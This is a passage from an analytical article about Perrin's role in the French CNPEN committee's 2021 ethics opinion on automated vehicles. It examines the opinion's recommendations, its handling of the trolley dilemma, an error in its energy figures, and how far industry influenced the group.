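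Evans went further in July 2025, when she told the field to "stop talking about the trolley problem" at a symposium on connected cars in Geneva's AI for Good series. In that thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. She is the same Katherine Evans as in the 2016 paper. The ITU page *Katherine Evans* introduces "Dr. Katie Evans" as a Sorbonne specialist in the ethics of these vehicles, and her e-mail address in the 2023 chapter also uses the name Katie.

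In *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, a set of slides giving her personal views, Evans (2025) describes an "old school" that lasted from 2014 to 2020 and concentrated on abstract moral theories, lethal decisions and public acceptability. AVEthics matches that description closely, so she was criticising her own early work as well as other people's. She does not abandon dilemmas entirely, but argues that the ethics of automated vehicles is not "just" about critical situations. She describes a newer school that looks at AI over a vehicle's whole life and at its effects on people's rights.

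Two of the problems she raises are directly relevant to valences. The first is how much information a car should have about the people around it, given that accident recorders, remote operation and passenger monitoring all require data. The second is what a car can reliably detect, even in normal conditions. To rank people by age, a car would have to be able to estimate strangers' ages and be permitted to do so.

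Research on dilemmas has still continued. Gros (2026) addresses morally complex choices in uncertain traffic with a modified form of utilitarianism in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, a Utrecht dissertation from January. The CNPEN gave the dilemma its own heading in the chapter on road safety and dependability of its 2021 opinion.

### The Brussels panel

On 15 November 2016, while AVEthics was getting under way, Perrin also discussed AI at a summit in Brussels organised by IEEE, the international association of engineers. According to IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2016), he sat on a panel about risk and reward in autonomous systems with Chatila, Kay Firth-Butterfield and Juha Heikkilä. Firth-Butterfield had co-founded a consortium on the law and ethics of AI at the University of Texas, and Heikkilä headed the European Commission's unit for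 robotics and AI.

The organisers asked the panel whether developers should work without restrictions or whether principles, regulation or even pre-emptive bans were necessary. Cars were only part of the subject, as the organisers' examples ranged from healthcare to warfare. A separate panel, which included neither Perrin nor Chatila, discussed whether engineers can program human ethics into machines, the question closest to AVEthics.

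The organisers' description does not show what Perrin thought. IEEE published a 101-minute video of the discussion, and *Artificial intelligence and ethics* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) mentions a final report on the summit. Neither IEEE's page nor Kirkpatrick's quotes him, so his position on regulation in 2016 remains unknown.

The panel shows that his work with Chatila extended beyond a single paper. They met again three years later in the CNPEN's working group on automated vehicles, for which ActuIA lists Chatila as one of two rapporteurs.

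## The CNPEN and its opinion on automated vehicles

The CNPEN came out of about ten years of effort by French computer scientists to give their field an ethics body like the CCNE, which has advised on medicine and biology since 1983. Max Dauchet, who chaired a forerunner called CERNA, describes this effort in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, 2022), the CNPEN's own book. In 2010 the CNRS and Inria, the national computer science institute, each began studying the question. In 2012 France's public research bodies set up CERNA to address the ethics of digital research. Its members struggled at first to produce opinions, because the subjects were still vague and few people cared about them.

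In September 2018 the CCNE offered to help create a national committee. On 15 July 2019 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe wrote to the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, to ask for a pilot that would look in particular at chatbots, AI in medical diagnosis and the "autonomous vehicle". According to CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), the new committee planned its first full meeting for 4 December 2019. Claude Kirchner of Inria directed the committee, whose 27 members included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, doctors, a member of parliament and several people from business. Within months it was writing about contact-tracing apps because of the pandemic, while its group on vehicles continued its work.

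No letter appointing Perrin has been found, nor any explanation of why the committee wanted him. According to the launch announcement, the committee would include digital specialists from companies as well as universities. Perrin probably filled one of those places, though he was a physicist. His notice in the CNPEN's list of members mentions an interest in "caring through technology" alongside automated vehicles. The phrase could refer to machines that help sick or elderly people, or to the "ethics of care", a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. No text by Perrin on either subject has been found.

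Perrin wrote one of the 14 individual chapters in the committee's 2022 book. In Germain and colleagues' one-sentence summary, he invites readers to consider the ecological and digital transitions together and to put equality and justice first. This is the clearest sign of an ethical position of his own, and it concerns the environment and fairness rather than machine ethics.

The pilot led to a permanent body, though slowly. CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) announced the decree of 23 May 2024 that created the successor, now usually called the CCNEN. By then the CNPEN had produced nine opinions, some jointly with the CCNE. President Macron appointed Kirchner to lead the new body for three years, according to CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). The other twenty members were not appointed until September 2025, and Perrin is not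 among the names in Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025).

His absence means little, since only Kirchner and six others of the original 27 members continued. The seat for a person with knowledge of business, industry and working life went to Marianne Tordeux-Bitker, who trained as a lawyer and directs public affairs at a mutual insurer, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025).

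### Perrin's role in the working group

Perrin was one of four ordinary members of the group on automated vehicles. The others were Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the atomic energy research body CEA; Claire Levallois-Barth, a law professor at Télécom Paris; and Caroline Martin, a retired senior administrative judge. Two rapporteurs, Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier, led the group. Chatila was Perrin's co-author from 2016, and Tessier studies the ethics of robots at the aerospace laboratory ONERA. The group also had two invited members, one from the transport ministry and one from a government programme on making AI reliable. Two more CNPEN members contributed to its work.

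The CNPEN adopted the resulting text, Opinion No. 2, on 7 April 2021 by a unanimous vote of the members present. It did not publish an attendance list or members' individual positions. Perrin very likely supported the opinion, which he had helped to prepare, but the text does not show which passages he wrote or argued against, or whether he attended the meeting. The published version dates from slightly after the vote, since its annex on liability describes two government ordinances dated 14 April.

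Chatila and Tessier presented the opinion at a public conference in Paris that December. The VP-IP Chair's *Conference Autonomous vehicles* (2021) lists Perrin as a member of the group but not as a speaker. The programme ended with a debate between the group and the audience, so he may have spoken then.

### Automated, not autonomous

The first of the opinion's 19 recommendations is about vocabulary. Roboticists call a robot autonomous if it carries out its task without human intervention once programmed, whereas autonomy in people means the ability to set one's own goals and choose one's actions freely. The CNPEN feared that the public would apply the second meaning to cars and imagine a vehicle that "chooses" whom to run over. It therefore asked the authorities to use the term *véhicule à conduite automatisée*, "vehicle with automated driving", in regulations. It also objected to "driving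 delegation" because the phrase may suggest that the machine takes over part of the driver's moral or even legal responsibility.

The distinction is sound, and "automated" is the more accurate word. It is less certain that "autonomous" does much harm, as the committee cited no survey or experiment on how people understand it. The committee also used similar language itself when it described the car's software as making "decisions" about the route. It described a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 as involving a car in automated driving mode, although Tesla's Autopilot was an assistance system that required the driver to keep watching the road. Confusing driver assistance with automated driving is more dangerous than the confusion about free will, and replacing "autonomous" with "automated" would not prevent it.

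The committee wanted strict testing and approval of the software, whatever the technology, including machine learning in critical functions such as braking. It also said that a vehicle must not keep learning while in use, because its behaviour could become unpredictable. This demand appears in the body of the text but not in the numbered recommendations. The German ethics commission on automated driving had asked only for technical limits on such learning.

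The case for a ban is strong. An authority approves a particular version of the software, and if each car then changes with experience, the tests no longer apply to what is on the road. The ban would not stop a manufacturer from collecting data from its cars, training a new version at the factory and sending it out as an update. But every update also raises the question of whether the approval still holds, and the committee did not address updates.

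The committee also wanted owners of private vehicles always to have a choice between manual and automated driving, to preserve human control. In automated mode, it would allow only standard, certified settings, since a "sporty" setting affects other people's safety and the flow of traffic. But this reasoning applies equally to manual driving. If the software drives better than the owner, an owner who takes the wheel also puts others at risk. The committee did not explain why it put freedom first for manual driving and safety first for automated settings.

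In 2021 the CNPEN could leave the matter open because it considered the safety benefit unproven. Most planned deployments were in places with few accidents, such as reserved areas and low-speed zones, and the committee asked manufacturers for realistic simulations and larger trials. The evidence has since improved. At the end of 2025 the American robotaxi company Waymo claimed an accident rate one tenth that of human drivers. Thomas Matagne, who heads the mobility company Ecov, quotes this figure in *Reprendre la main sur le véhicule autonome*, a May 2026 note in a series from the French government's planning commission, but warns that it is debatable and does not transfer directly to Europe. If European results come anywhere near it, though, a guaranteed manual mode will be much harder to defend.

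### The dilemma without a recommendation

The CNPEN treated the dilemma as a thought experiment about human moral choice that people have transferred to machines. A real car in an emergency has incomplete data, uncertain measurements and very little time. Its software calculates rather than reasons morally, and it acts according to algorithms that a designer wrote beforehand. The vehicle is therefore not a moral agent, and it makes no sense to speak of its "decision to kill".

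In case the dilemma did become a practical problem, the committee listed five possible responses, which it considered compatible with one another:

- Local authorities could restrict automated vehicles, for example by banning them from some urban areas.
- Automated vehicles could have their own lanes, with manual driving everywhere else.
- The software could choose its behaviour at random, to break the chain of causes leading to the harm and discourage people from seeing the car as a moral agent.
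- Legislators could write explicit rules for dilemmas into law, after checking that software can apply them.
- The control software could treat a dilemma like any other situation, with no special procedure.

It recommended none of them. The summary states only that the group had dealt with the question without making a recommendation.

The committee is right that the car's behaviour comes from its designers, but this settles less than it seems to have hoped. The designers then face the moral question, and they still have to decide what the software will do. Software with no special procedure for dilemmas will also distribute harm, but nobody will have examined how. The random option is the weakest of the five, because somebody still has to decide to use chance, and the car would be unpredictable, which was the committee's reason for rejecting learning on the road. If dilemmas turn out to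 matter, explicit rules in law are preferable because they would at least make the choice public and open to challenge. The German commission had already proposed some rules of this kind.

In their 2016 AVEthics paper, Perrin and his co-authors called the vehicle an artificial moral agent and proposed values for road users. The opinion does neither, but both texts treat the car as incapable of moral reasoning and leave the hard choices to human designers.

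The two texts do not show that Perrin changed his mind, since one was a research plan by six people and the other a committee's compromise. Signatures on such texts reveal little about each signatory's views. Chatila, for example, co-signed an article in October 2020 with a sample ranking of road users by age, and six months later he was a rapporteur of the opinion. Either he saw no conflict between exploring a method and declining to recommend one, or he accepted wording that was not entirely his own. The same could be true of Perrin.

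### A mistake about energy

The CNPEN was sceptical of the promise, often made by promoters of automated vehicles, that they would consume less energy. It wrote that sensors and computers raise a vehicle's consumption by 3 to 20 percent, while smoother driving, travel in convoy and better-managed junctions could save an average of 9 percent. By simple subtraction, the net effect would range from a 6 percent saving to an 11 percent increase.

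The committee took its figures from *Life Cycle Assessment of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Gawron, Keoleian and colleagues, 2018) but misread them. The 3 to 20 percent for the equipment's extra consumption is correct. But the 9 percent is the saving that remains after subtracting that consumption, so the committee in effect counted it twice. Before the subtraction, the saving from better driving must be at least about 12 percent. Gawron and colleagues also gave the figure as "up to" 9 percent in their base case, not as an average. The committee also wanted to add the consumption of communication networks, although the 3 to 20 percent already includes data transmission.

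The mistake makes automation look worse per kilometre than the research suggests, but it barely weakens the committee's wider argument that cars may drive more kilometres. Robotaxis might cruise while waiting for customers, and owners might have their cars circle the block if that cost less than parking. Evidence since then supports this worry. Matagne reports that almost 44 percent of Waymo's journeys are empty and that its cars carry 0.73 people on average, compared with 1.07 in French cars on the way to work. If the share of empty journeys also holds for distance, a robotaxi drives about 1.8 kilometres for every kilometre with a passenger, far more than a 9 percent saving can offset.

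In a thesis that includes the 2018 study, however, Gawron calculated that a well-planned fleet of electric driverless taxis could cut cumulative greenhouse gas emissions by 60 percent between 2020 and 2050, and by up to 87 percent with cleaner electricity, shared rides and other improvements. Because emissions depend so much on how people use the vehicles, the committee was right to ask for an environmental approval covering the vehicle, its infrastructure and its use together. Approval procedures at the time covered only the vehicle.

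### A Renault executive in the group

Perrin was the only one of the six core members from industry, and Renault had an obvious interest in the result. The group also heard Anne Guillaume, Renault's specialist in road safety and health. Renault and the transport ministry therefore each had people both in the group and among those it heard. The CNPEN published no declarations of interest with the opinion and did not say whether anyone had withdrawn from any part of the discussion.

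There were good reasons to include someone who knew the industry. Manufacturers do not publish exactly how their systems work or how far they have progressed, and the committee complained that this made independent assessment difficult. Such a member could tell the others when a witness was being optimistic, though he could also steer them towards conclusions that suited carmakers.

The choice of witnesses is more troubling than Perrin's seat. Seven of the ten organisations the group heard made vehicles or ran transport services: Renault, PSA, Alstom, the shuttle maker Navya, and the operators RATP, Keolis and Transdev. The other three were the transport ministry and the metropolitan authorities of Lyon and Rouen. Nobody represented pedestrians, cyclists, accident victims, disabled passengers, professional drivers or insurers, although the opinion affects all of them.

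Even so, the text does not look like the work of a carmakers' lobby. The committee questioned each of the usual arguments for automation and even asked whether people should travel less. It proposed consulting residents before automated public transport starts in their area, with jobs and the environment on the agenda, and again before private or shared automated vehicles are allowed on local roads. Carmakers would be unlikely to welcome the second consultation, because their cars could be allowed to drive themselves in one district but not in the next. The committee also warned that support for the car industry must not lead to lax environmental approval.

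Other parts of the opinion suit the industry better. Manufacturers would run the safety trials themselves, and the state would plan the connected roads that their vehicles need. The most noticeable gap is liability. When the CNPEN was launched, its tasks included the division of responsibility between manufacturer, insurer and user, but it dealt with this in an annex and made no recommendation. It still concludes there that responsibility for accidents would logically fall on the companies behind a technical failure, and it considers whether a manufacturer should be liable automatically whenever the system is driving. Without minutes, nobody can say whether Perrin influenced the decision to make no recommendation, and lawyers' uncertainty about a new field explains it just as well.

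### What became of the recommendations

The committee's advice on vocabulary had little success. A French decree of 2018 on road trials already used "délégation de conduite", and so did the ordinance on criminal liability of 14 April 2021. The ordinance came a week after the committee's vote, when the advice was still unpublished, so the government can hardly have ignored it. But the term was still in use later. CCFA's *Le véhicule connecté et automatisé* (2025), an overview by the French carmakers' committee, gives it as the legal name and also uses "autonomous vehicle" freely.

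The rules on criminal liability took effect on 1 September 2022 and have covered freight since November 2024. A driver is not criminally liable for an offence that occurs while the automated system controls the vehicle. Driverless vehicles may operate only on predefined routes or in predefined zones, under remote supervision. The supervision requirement resembles the committee's demand that a remote operator be able to take over public or shared vehicles at any time. But the rules are based on the same ordinance of April 2021, so the opinion probably did not inspire them.

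France has held fairly large trials, as the committee wanted. SAM, the largest project the CCFA describes, began before the opinion came out and ran for four years until the end of 2023, with 40,000 users in 13 areas. It covered 135,000 kilometres, far too little to measure the rate of fatal accidents. The CCFA's survey of French and European rules mentions no environmental approval that includes infrastructure.

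The guaranteed manual mode has not yet become an issue at Renault. According to the CCFA, the company was keeping its private cars at levels 2 and 2+ in 2025, where the system assists but the driver must watch the road constantly. It was reserving full automation for public transport and working with the Chinese company WeRide on a minibus that needs no driver within a defined area. The state has similar priorities and wants 100 to 500 automated passenger services with no operator on board by 2030.

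Waymo was providing more than 450,000 rides a week by December 2025, and Matagne describes driverless vehicles as a commercial reality in the United States and China, while Europe depends on foreign technology. Navya, which had given evidence to Perrin's group, and its French competitor EasyMile went into receivership or were sold off in parts. Matagne also finds almost no public debate about driverless vehicles in Europe. The CNPEN had wanted local people to have a say before the vehicles arrived, and by May 2026 WeRide was already operating in Belgium, Spain and Switzerland.
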